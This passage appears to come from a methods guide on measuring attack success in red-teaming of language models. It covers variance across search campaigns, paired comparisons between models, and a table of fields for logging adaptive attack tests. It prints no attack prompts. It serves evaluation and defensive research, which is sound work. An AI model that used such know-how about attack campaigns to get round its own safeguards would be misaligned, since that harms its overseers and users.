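Running more searches is often a better use of money than making more fresh attempts after each one. Suppose testers run five searches on a model and follow each with 400 fresh attempts. If the attacks found by different searches have true success rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the average of the five results has a standard error of 1.8 points. Doubling the fresh attempts to 800 per search reduces the standard error only to 1.6 points, while doubling the number of searches reduces it to 1.2.

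Testers who can run only a few campaigns can pair them, with one on each model under matched conditions, and record which model broke more often in each pair. If the models are equally strong and ties are impossible, the probability that all five of five pairs favor the same model is 6%, and for six of six it is 3%. This simple test therefore needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, however many thousands of attempts each campaign contains. It requires no assumption about how results vary between campaigns.

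### What the log must contain

Ling and colleagues recommend logging the complete path of each adaptive test. For red-teaming, the log should let another analyst recalculate the rates under a different definition, cap, grader or mix of attacks. This requires a record of how testers made their choices, as well as the prompts and responses.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Campaign, tester or attacker model, and random seed | Measuring variation between campaigns and attackers |
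| Objective and how testers sampled it | Weighting results to a stated population of requests |
| Attack family, version and the model on which testers found it | Comparing equal mixes and checking for source-model bias |
| Attempt number, conversation turn and session | Calculating ASR@N and separating retries from new attempts |
| Model version, settings and outside safeguards | Checking that every attempt faced the same target |
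| Full input and response, including failed calls | Grading again with different success criteria |
| Every grader's verdict, with its version and any human correction | Estimating grader error and finding runs that ended on a false success |
| Probability of choosing that attack and objective | Inverse-probability weighting |
| Cap, reason for stopping, and times when testers looked at results | Handling censored objectives and correcting for repeated looks |
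| Search or measurement phase, and what the attacker remembered | Keeping search results out of the final rate |

The selection probabilities are the easiest field to lose. An analyst can sometimes reconstruct them for an automated scheduler from its code, starting state and earlier results, but not for a person who chose an attack on a hunch. A human team therefore has to plan some random attempts before the campaign starts and mark them in the log.
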